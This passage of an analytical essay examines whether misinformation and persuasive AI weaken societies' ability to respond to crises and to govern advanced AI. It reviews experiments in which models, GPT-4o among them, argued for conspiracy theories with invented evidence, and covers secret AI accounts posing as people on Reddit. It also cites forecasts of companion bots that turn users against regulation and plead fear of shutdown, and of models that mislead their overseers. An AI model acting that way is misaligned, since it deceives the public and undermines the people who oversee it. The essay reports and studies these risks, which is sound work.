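Fakes spread widely during the fighting between India and Pakistan. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and Indian news outlets repeated it. Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that never happened. People on both sides passed off old footage and video game clips as scenes from the fighting. Government secrecy made this easier. India, for instance, didn't publicly acknowledge that it had lost aircraft until the end of May, so for weeks people had to rely on rumours about Indian losses.

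At least one senior politician repeated misinformation. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies, but the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* showed that the front page was fabricated. However, Dar was boasting rather than making a decision about the war, and he spoke on 15 May, after the ceasefire.

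There is no public evidence that a fake changed a military decision on either side. The governments had their own radar and intelligence, and senior officers arranged the ceasefire by telephone. We should be a bit cautious about this, because governments rarely publish what their leaders believed during a crisis and would be embarrassed to admit that a deepfake had fooled them. False victories on television may also make it harder for leaders to compromise. India's top diplomat received heavy online abuse after announcing the ceasefire. Even so, both governments stopped fighting while much of the public still believed wildly exaggerated stories about how well the war was going.

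### Climate denial needed no AI

People who deny climate change have had much longer to do damage. From 1989 until the early 2000s the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that included oil companies and car makers, lobbied against limits on emissions and cast doubt on the science. According to a plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998, victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". By then, Exxon's own scientists had been predicting global warming quite accurately for about two decades.

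The campaigners needed to supply only a few credible-looking experts, because journalists who wanted balance would quote one of them against a climate scientist, and politicians who didn't want to act could say that the science wasn't settled. The campaigners didn't have to convince everyone or produce huge amounts of text, and although AI would have made the writing cheaper, oil companies could already afford writers.

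It's hard to say how much the denial campaign delayed action on climate change. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Many of those senators accepted that the climate was changing but objected over who should pay. Denial made it easier to do nothing, but that dispute would have caused a lot of delay even if nobody had lied.

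Climate denial is better evidence than COVID-19 for the epistemic security argument's claim that doubt can weaken a collective response for decades. Climate change gives people little immediate feedback. A bank's customers find out within days whether a rumour was true, but a voter in 1998 could spend the next 20 years believing that warming was a hoax without any obvious personal consequences.

### Would people behave the same way in something much worse?

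The effects on vaccination are mostly a few percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how close a society is to losing control. Suppose that each person with a disease would infect 2.5 others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine blocks infection completely. If a share *c* of people get vaccinated, each case infects

*R* = 2.5 × (1 − *c*)

others on average. At 87% coverage *R* is about 0.33, and losing 2.3 points raises it to about 0.38. The outbreak dies out quickly either way. At 56% coverage *R* is 1.10, and the same loss raises it to about 1.16. After 20 rounds of infection, or 100 days if each round takes five days, the number of new cases per round is nearly seven times as high as at the start without the loss and nearly 19 times as high with it. (This ignores the immunity people get from infection, and real COVID-19 vaccines blocked transmission only partly.) So a small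 effect on behaviour can make a large difference, but only in some circumstances.

A much deadlier disease would also change how people weigh the risks. In 2021 a healthy 25-year-old who worried about side effects could reasonably expect to survive COVID-19 without a vaccine. If a disease killed a third of the people who caught it, a story about one doctor's death after an injection would probably put off far fewer people. Many would stay at home without being told to, and governments would be more willing to make precautions compulsory and so depend less on persuasion.

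Fear could also make a crisis worse, because frightened people may hoard food, flee an infected city or, as in Southport, attack a group they blame. Trust can also decline during a long emergency. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* includes German data from 36 survey rounds between April 2020 and April 2022, in which the share of people who found the government's pandemic information credible fluctuated but fell overall. A ten-year catastrophe might reduce trust much more than COVID-19 did.

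It's reasonable to think that bad information and distrust make the response to a pandemic somewhat worse, which can mean a great many deaths, and that distrust probably matters more than outright falsehoods. But we can't infer from this how much they raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, because 13% more infections in a pandemic that humanity survives doesn't imply a 13% higher chance of extinction. These numbers are even less useful for nuclear war, where a few leaders make the decisions.

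## How far do synthetic media and persuasive AI change what people believe?

In those crises, people did most of the damage with ordinary text, old footage and misleading headlines. AI could still make the next crisis worse in two ways. It can produce fake articles, pictures and recordings, which then have to reach an audience. It can also talk with one person and answer their doubts as they come up. So far there is little evidence that fakes have changed many minds, but repeated experiments have found that conversations with AI change minds.

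### Fake content still needs an audience

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the best-known case against worrying in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They respond to three fears: that AI will increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. Falsehoods were already cheap to make and free to read, and many go unnoticed. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumes most of it. If these users already have as much as they want, using AI to write more won't make much difference.

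Simon and colleagues point out that people have been able to make polished fakes with Photoshop for decades, and that a polished fake may look less authentic than a rough one. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Since most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to boost the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

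They say that delivering each tailored message to its reader costs more than writing it. They also think targeted political advertising has small effects, although the introduction to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says most scholars accept that such targeting works. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

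The argument about demand is weakest in an emergency, because extra supply matters when people want information they can't get, as they did after the Southport attack. Inventing a false name for the suspect took no AI, but AI would matter more for a claim that people would believe only with video or audio evidence, such as a minister announcing that the banks will close. The argument also doesn't cover people who weren't looking for a falsehood, such as the victims of investment scams. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with plenty of competing news outlets.

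### Deepfakes in elections

Before the 2024 American election, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* described two camps. One expected AI to cause a deluge of misinformation, while the other thought misinformation might increase but would have little effect. The second camp's prediction has been more accurate so far. Stockwell told MPs that few worrying cases turned up in Britain's 2024 general election or its 2026 local elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

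The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 political deepfakes from around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay tell readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

Ireland came close to the dramatic scenario that Stockwell said people had feared. A few days before the presidential election of October 2025, a realistic fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes. Her win is only mildly reassuring, because a candidate with a huge lead can lose some voters to a hoax and still win.

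In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate. The alleged campaign worked by making him look popular, which doesn't require a convincing deepfake.

Counts of viral fakes leave out what people send each other privately. They also don't measure whether people have started to doubt genuine recordings.

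### Will people stop believing recordings?

Recordings can settle arguments about what somebody said, and they give people who know they are being recorded a reason to be careful. If anyone can fake a recording, recordings might no longer do either. Some writers expect this to cause a general breakdown of knowledge.

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues against warnings that deepfakes will undermine our trust in recordings. On this view, that trust depends on social norms as well as on technology. People have doctored photographs almost since photography began, so convincing fakes are nothing new. Newspapers, courts and other institutions protect us through rules about how to make and handle recordings, and these rules can adapt. Habgood-Coote doesn't say that deepfakes are harmless, but thinks people have concentrated too much on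 technical remedies and too little on social ones.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that deepfakes will make knowledge impossible, but it is less reassuring about a crisis that lasts a weekend. A court can spend months establishing where a recording came from, but a bank's customers may have to decide within an hour whether to withdraw their money. Professional norms also don't restrain people who post anonymously.

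The liar's dividend is a narrower worry that researchers have tested. Donald Trump gave an early example when he questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which he boasted about groping women. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real scandals and then read an invented response from the politician involved. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or saying nothing. These false claims worked when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen a video of it. They didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

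So the liar's dividend exists, but politicians benefited from it mainly when they denied written reports, which they could do without deepfakes. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that it doesn't depend on AI, and that partisanship and prior trust in the politician probably matter more. But the result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, when people had better reasons to believe what they saw.

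### Conversations do change opinions

The evidence on conversational AI is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average.

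Compared with a control group, a chat moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. (A much smaller study by Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages.) A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

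Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to find out what made the models persuasive:

- **Facts.** Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
- **Training.** In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies, a second model predicted which would change the person's mind most, and the participant saw only that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.
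- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Personal details.** Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points, which supports Simon and colleagues on personalisation.

The second result matters most for misuse, because a propagandist who trains a small model can avoid the safeguards that large companies put on their own models.

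Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than inaccurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

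The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model which needs enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones". This is still bad for the public, because a campaign that aims only to persuade may spread falsehoods without trying to.

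### Presidential candidates and newer models

People have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. Hause Lin (not the Lin who warned of an information dystopia) and colleagues tested whether AI could shift opinions about candidates in a *Nature* study, which Waldron (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. About two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The pro-Harris model's effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

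Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Rand said that about one person in ten in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, reported changing how they meant to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the American study remained a month later.

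The difference between countries may reflect how much people had already heard about Trump. If so, AI persuasion should work best on questions where people haven't made up their minds. Crises produce many such questions, such as whether a new disease is dangerous.

Rand worked on both of these studies and on most of the conspiracy research below, so it is useful that a Yale group has tested persuasion separately. In early 2025 that group found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign adverts. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models were more persuasive than adverts. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advert. These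 figures measure the change in the share of people who supported the policy, and even a slight shift in opinion can move someone from one side to the other, so they aren't comparable with the 100-point scales above.

In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had chatbots argue against whatever the participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at about 19 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at about 12. Telling the models to use facts made those two more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. So facts may not be the general explanation Hackenburg and colleagues took them to be. Opinions were measured only straight after the chat, so we don't know how long these larger shifts last.

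Models have become more capable since the 2025 experiments, and AI has since beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations. The 2025 figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how persuasive current models can be in experiments.

### Persuasion works for true and false claims

Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, which left 2,044 people in the main analyses. The conversations still reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

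A professional fact-checker reviewed claims the model made and rated 99.2% of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, found that the effect persisted through most changes to the conversation. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to conspiracy theories about events still in the news, which is closer to what a government would need in an emergency.

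But most participants in the 2024 study still believed their conspiracy theory afterwards. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News that the needs that draw people to such theories remain (*Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*).

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Each of 3,996 Americans picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just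 as readily and nearly as effectively.

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This person's confidence rose to 99% after a chat full of invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second chat corrected the false claims.

That recovery was more extreme than most, but on average corrections still left people believing the theory a little less than they had at the start. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguing for one had little effect on their posts.

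The researchers also tried telling the model to use only accurate arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards protect people who use a well-run company's chatbot, but they don't stop somebody who trains their own model. Most people who have been misled will also never have a second conversation that corrects the first.

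I think this experiment matters more to the epistemic security argument than the election studies do. A voter who changes their mind after hearing good evidence is reasoning well, so the important question is whether people respond more to true claims than to false ones. On average, the participants hardly did. Those who talked to the misleading model also rated its arguments as stronger, and afterward trusted AI more, than those who were told the truth.

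### Why the effects may shrink outside experiments

People have to start talking to a chatbot before it can persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to get them to start. They spent about $200 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. In another campaign they offered people a dollar, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that advert (less than 1%) sent at least two messages.

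Including the cost of running the model, an unpaid conversation cost $3.68. The researchers assumed that each one has the effect they had seen about a month after their experiment, an increase of five percentage points in support. One persuaded voter then costs

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74.

Paying participants brought the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot down to as little as $48, compared with an estimated $100 for YouTube adverts.

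That comparison assumes that a chatbot's effect survives outside the experiment far better than an advert's. The team asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in an experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1% for adverts but 100% for the chatbot, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well the chatbot works. If we use 14% for both, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots cost between $340 and $530. More than 14% of a chatbot's effect could survive, because somebody who types replies is paying attention. Still, at these costs a campaign would have little reason to replace its adverts with chatbots.

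Experiments also test persuasion in unusually favourable conditions. The participants are mostly people who take surveys for money, and those in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues found that people kept chatting for about seven turns, although they could have stopped after two and still been paid. But those people had already set aside time for a survey, and weren't choosing between a political argument and entertainment.

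The *Nature* and *Science* studies assigned the direction of persuasion at random so that they wouldn't shift opinion overall. If rival parties all had equally good chatbots, their effects on overall opinion might also cancel out. That would protect election results better than it protects what people know, because two misleading chatbots can leave average opinion unchanged while giving both sides' supporters more false beliefs.

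### Why they may grow

Whoever controls a chatbot doesn't have to pay Meta for ads to reach the people who already use it. Six of the main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. The persuasion also doesn't have to look political. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist, suggested to Science News that someone asking about dinner might be told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

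A slant in a popular chatbot also wouldn't cancel out the way rival campaigns do. If half the country asks the same model whether a vaccine is safe, its mistakes all push in the same direction, even if nobody intended that. In the *Nature* study, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Nearly all the experiments involve one conversation with a stranger. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. Simon and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that AI might befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as entirely speculative. It's less speculative now that people use chatbots every day, though experiments lasting a few minutes can't measure how large the effect would be. A long relationship could also make users harder to persuade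 if they have seen their chatbot get things wrong.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn about large groups of AI-controlled accounts that work together. They say these accounts could keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations, and adjust their messages to what works, with little human supervision. The co-authors include Rand and Nick Bostrom, who earlier worried mainly about a single AI persuading the people guarding it.

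Old-fashioned bots repeat themselves, which makes them easier to spot. Accounts that argue, joke and disagree on small points could look much more like a real crowd. They would exploit the shortcut Seger described, where people believe what many others seem to believe. Part of the argument about demand also doesn't apply to a swarm, because it can help its own posts win attention. The article is a warning about what is possible and doesn't measure how many people a swarm would persuade.

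One experiment hints at how persuasive AI can be outside a survey. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and some of the accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience. According to a draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. But the users had asked strangers to argue with them, which few people do, and the researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

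### A change of opinion is not a breakdown in reasoning

The epistemic security argument depends on AI damaging a society's ability to find things out and act on them. An average shift in opinion of a few points, or even ten, doesn't show such damage. Politicians, friends and newspapers change people's opinions all the time, and a society in which nobody could be persuaded would be very bad at correcting its mistakes. Vargiu and Nai see some hope in the results because people responded best to politeness and evidence.

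However, surveys of what people believe could miss the most important damage. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI misinformation was already "undermining social trust". People can lose trust without adopting any false belief. For example, the reader of Seger's nuclear text message doesn't know whether to act on a true warning, and a survey that measures only whether people believe fakes would not detect that harm.

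There is some evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which 2,005 British people watched a deepfake of Barack Obama. It was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to fool them, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. This might be a sensible reaction, because a lot of that news deserves little trust. It would be a problem if people also stopped trusting good sources, but the liar's dividend experiments found no general loss of trust in the media.

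A better test would show people genuine and fake items together and count how often they believe the fake ones and doubt the genuine ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) did something like this when they tested remedies for misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones.

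## How does the worry apply to the development of advanced AI itself?

With advanced AI, the same technology could create the danger and weaken people's ability to deal with it. A rumour about a vaccine, by contrast, can make an epidemic worse but doesn't make the virus more infectious. As companies build more capable models, the models may become harder to control and better at misleading the people whose job is to control them. Dafoe made a short version of this argument in 2020, when he warned that democracies that deliberate badly would probably handle advanced AI badly.

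The public can influence the few people who build or regulate advanced AI only indirectly, mostly through elections. But engineers and officials ask chatbots for advice too, so bad reasoning could also start with them.

### Two early forecasts

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagined several ways AI could help people persuade each other. "Analyzers" would work out which messages move which audiences, and "feeders" would choose what people read, as social media algorithms already do. Chatbots would argue with people directly, while "coaches" would follow a human conversation and suggest what to say next. His more exotic ideas included drugs that make people suggestible.

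Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described all this as speculation and didn't expect the world to go mad. He thought persuasion tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He still thought this mattered for AI safety, because a society that gets worse at noticing and solving problems will also get worse at handling those of AI safety.

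He added that the deadline that matters is the last moment at which people can still reduce the risk, which may come well before any AI takes over. Suppose a safety treaty takes five years to negotiate when politicians argue sensibly and eight when they don't. If they argue badly, negotiations must start three years earlier to finish in time, even if AI develops no faster.

Kokotajlo also expected political and religious movements to use the tools to keep their own members loyal. At first he predicted fewer, stronger ideologies, since the biggest movements would have the most money and data. He later accepted a reader's point that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than misaligned AI.

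Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, was more specific in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She described three things an AI might be able to do to about half the people who used it, and estimated the chance of each:

| Effect on about half of users | Chance |
|---|---|
| They trust the AI more than other sources for the next few days, although they know it may be lying | 15% |
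| After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it influences them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

These are the chances that about $100 million of extra effort could produce the ability at least a year before AI could make and carry out long-term plans. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". Once AI could plan in this way, she thought, the main worry would be AI that seeks power, with persuasion as just one of its methods.

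Barnes had good reason to think that persuasion would be easy to train. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, and after each one a company can ask whether the person changed their mind. Checking whether the AI's explanation was correct takes an expert, who costs more and works more slowly. A company that trains on what users like may therefore end up with a system that tells them what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to produce propaganda.

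In her pessimistic scenario for the early 2030s, AI companies use their companion bots to turn the public against proposed government rules that the companies dislike, and people feel sorry for a companion that says it is afraid of modification or shutdown. One reader of the post asked GPT-3, an early language model, what it thought of a bill to restrict persuasive chatbots. In five tries, it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. GPT-3 showed no consistent position on the bill, but a company could have trained it to take one.

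Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was perhaps ten times smaller than that from ordinary alignment failure. She also warned that earlier predictions of a decline in public reasoning had mostly been wrong.

### Which assumptions have held up?

Barnes doubted that brief contact would change many minds, partly because political canvassing has so little effect. Experiments have since found that a few minutes of conversation with AI can shift opinions, so she was too cautious on this point. But those experiments measured answers to survey questions and didn't show people trusting a chatbot over their other sources, which the first row of the table requires.

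Barnes also guessed that persuasion would rely mostly on rhetorical flourish and fake empathy, and Kokotajlo expected AI to learn which tricks work on which sorts of people. Hackenburg's team, however, found that facts generally worked better than psychological techniques, and that using personal details added very little. Kokotajlo's expectation of gradual progress looks more accurate so far, as does Barnes's claim that feedback from conversations would make persuasion easy to train.

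The forecasts about companions and assistants are harder to score. Barnes's central scenario for 2026 had useful but "obviously limited" assistants, which understates what they can do now. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that millions of people use language models as companions and guides, and that the models rival search engines for some kinds of question. Such wide use doesn't show how far a company could steer people's opinions over months. Neither forecast came with evidence that worse public reasoning would lead to worse decisions about AI.

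### "Eroded epistemics"

In the technical AI safety paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed "eroded epistemics" as one of eight speculative hazards, alongside more familiar ones such as deception and power-seeking. They meant that highly persuasive AI or a flood of misinformation might make humanity less rational.

They also defended work on indirect causes like this one, pointing out that investigators of industrial accidents have largely stopped looking for a single root cause because failures in complex systems usually have many interacting causes. Their list of factors includes "leadership epistemics", meaning how aware and prudent an organisation's leaders are and how well the organisation thinks as a group. This helps address the difficulty that few people control AI, because a laboratory whose managers explain away warning signs is dangerous even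 if the country's voters are sensible.

Hendrycks and Mazeika summarise risk in a loose formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate an answer. Poor public reasoning would presumably affect mostly the last term. They note that the ability to cope may be zero once people have lost control of a powerful AI. If so, good reasoning can help only before that point, which fits Kokotajlo's point about deadlines.

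*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) brought the worry to a wider audience. AI friends could exploit their users' trust, and a flood of tailored falsehoods could drive people to rely on a handful of authorities. Alternatively, the few companies able to build the best AI could control the information people trust. If people fear that anything from outside their own group might be a sophisticated lie, they lose what the paper calls "consensus reality", a shared picture of the basic facts. Among other things, this would make it harder for humanity to "have a conversation as a species" about existential risks from AI.

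This states the special case clearly, but in only one sentence, in a section that lists persuasive AI with bioterrorism as a malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. That seems too strong, since people are also influenced by colleagues, families and their own experience, and experiments so far have found much smaller effects.

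### Too much change to judge

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think "epistemic disruption" is one of the challenges that would follow, and they describe four ways it could do damage.

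Super-persuasion is the familiar one. Anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists arguing for a falsehood.

Stubbornness is almost the opposite of super-persuasion. People who know that AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments, including correct ones. An official could then dismiss a sound warning about a dangerous model because an AI wrote it. Both problems could easily occur together, with people trusting their own side's AI completely and everyone else's not at all. Training people to resist super-persuasion could also make them more stubborn, much as the remedies Hoes tested made people doubt true claims as well as false ones.

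MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about viral ideologies. The lie that Jews murdered Christians for their blood lasted for centuries, so an idea doesn't have to be true or useful to spread. In the past, practical life limited false beliefs somewhat, because a farmer with silly ideas about when to plant would go hungry. If AI does the farming, the farmer can keep those ideas and still eat. AI could also search deliberately for ideas that spread well.

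Finally, people might ignore discoveries that should change their plans. Heliocentrism and evolution upset the societies that first heard of them, and AI might produce several such ideas in a few years, at a time when people have learned to distrust its arguments.

The speed of change makes all of this harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into one decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that rate, a regulator who took two years to write a rule about AI would finish it after 20 years' worth of change at the old pace.

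This is a strong reason to prepare early if progress does accelerate that much, but it is a different problem from misinformation, because a perfectly honest and well-informed public would also run out of time.

### When everyone asks the same source

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses less on people believing fakes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe "epistemic erosion" as the combined result of many individually sensible decisions. For example, a newspaper short of money uses AI to write articles, a platform filters posts with software, and a research group uses AI to publish faster. Checking what is true remains possible, but it takes more effort than most people will make. Some give up, which Grey and Segerie call "epistemic learned helplessness", and AI gradually replaces human experts as the authority people consult.

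Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, consider future AI agents that gather and publish knowledge with little human supervision. In their example, an agent assigned to report on market sentiment reads a made-up story about a company's impending collapse and reports it as news, and other agents repeat it. A person checking the story then finds what seem to be several sources, although they all trace back to the same made-up story. Some agents could also make a false prediction come true by trading on it.

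They also worry about "cognitive deskilling". Someone who always asks an AI may get worse at reasoning alone, and an agent that solves problems before its user notices them could also weaken the user's curiosity. This could happen even with an AI that is nearly always right, and it might happen faster, because users would have less reason to check its answers.

Another risk is that the systems all make the same mistakes, because their makers use overlapping data and aim for similar goals. Suppose five officials have to decide whether a new AI model is safe to release, and each consults a different adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If all five officials ask the same AI, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the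 officials will all agree, so there will be no disagreement that might have made them look again.

The example matters more when the question is about AI, because the company that made the adviser may have a financial interest in the answer. Even an honest company could pass its blind spots on to the officials who regulate it.

Marchal and colleagues cite studies of reduced critical thinking among people who use AI, but they mostly describe what could happen in the future. People have also long relied on sources they couldn't check, such as doctors and newspapers. Dependence on AI does harm only if the AI is a worse source than the ones it replaces, or if people lose a skill they will later need.

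### Could AI make public reasoning better?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, despite their four worries. AI could add context to misleading claims within minutes, faster than the volunteers who do this through Community Notes on X. It can also argue at length without losing patience, and Costello's experiments show that such conversations can weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

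AI could also forecast the effects of a policy before a government adopts it. Expert forecasters still beat the best language models at the time, but the researchers expected AI to overtake them. Everyone can later see whether a forecast was right, so a public record of good forecasts would give people a reason to trust one AI over another that merely sounds convincing.

Marchal and colleagues also suggest smaller-scale uses. A patient could ask an AI to explain a doctor's jargon and suggest questions, and a client could ask it to check a financial adviser's recommendation for conflicts of interest. In a committee that is agreeing too quickly, an AI could argue the other side. These uses would help with AI governance too, since a minister without a technical background is in much the same position as the patient when an AI company explains its product.

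Whether the good effects outweigh the bad ones depends a lot on whether users reward accuracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that people will prefer honest and reliable models, so competition will push companies to build them. Barnes expected that on contested questions people would give the best ratings to assistants that argued for what they already believed. Both could be right about different questions, since a user soon notices when an AI gives the wrong train times but may never find out that its account of a political dispute was slanted.

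The same gap makes it hard to know what a good track record proves. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an AI that proves itself on questions people can check will earn trust on harder ones. Barnes's assistant, in the third row of the table, gains influence this way, because people who find it right about everyday matters believe it about everything else. Users can't tell the hopeful case from the worrying one, so somebody independent would have to test the AI on contested questions, for example by checking whether it argues equally well for both sides.

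Whether truthful or manipulative systems come first also matters. Barnes thought that people who already used truthful assistants could rely on them to filter out later manipulation. If manipulative systems came first, whoever controlled them could interfere with any attempt to certify the truthful ones. Certification is also risky because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, an authoritarian government could build a fact-checker that corrects most common errors but lies about the government's human rights record.

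Researchers could settle part of the question by giving officials an AI adviser that is usually right but sometimes wrong, and counting how often they catch its mistakes. They could then remove the adviser and check whether the officials' judgment is worse than before they had it. If officials decide better with AI, catch most of its errors and keep their own skills, the case that dependence on AI is a risk to AI governance becomes much weaker.

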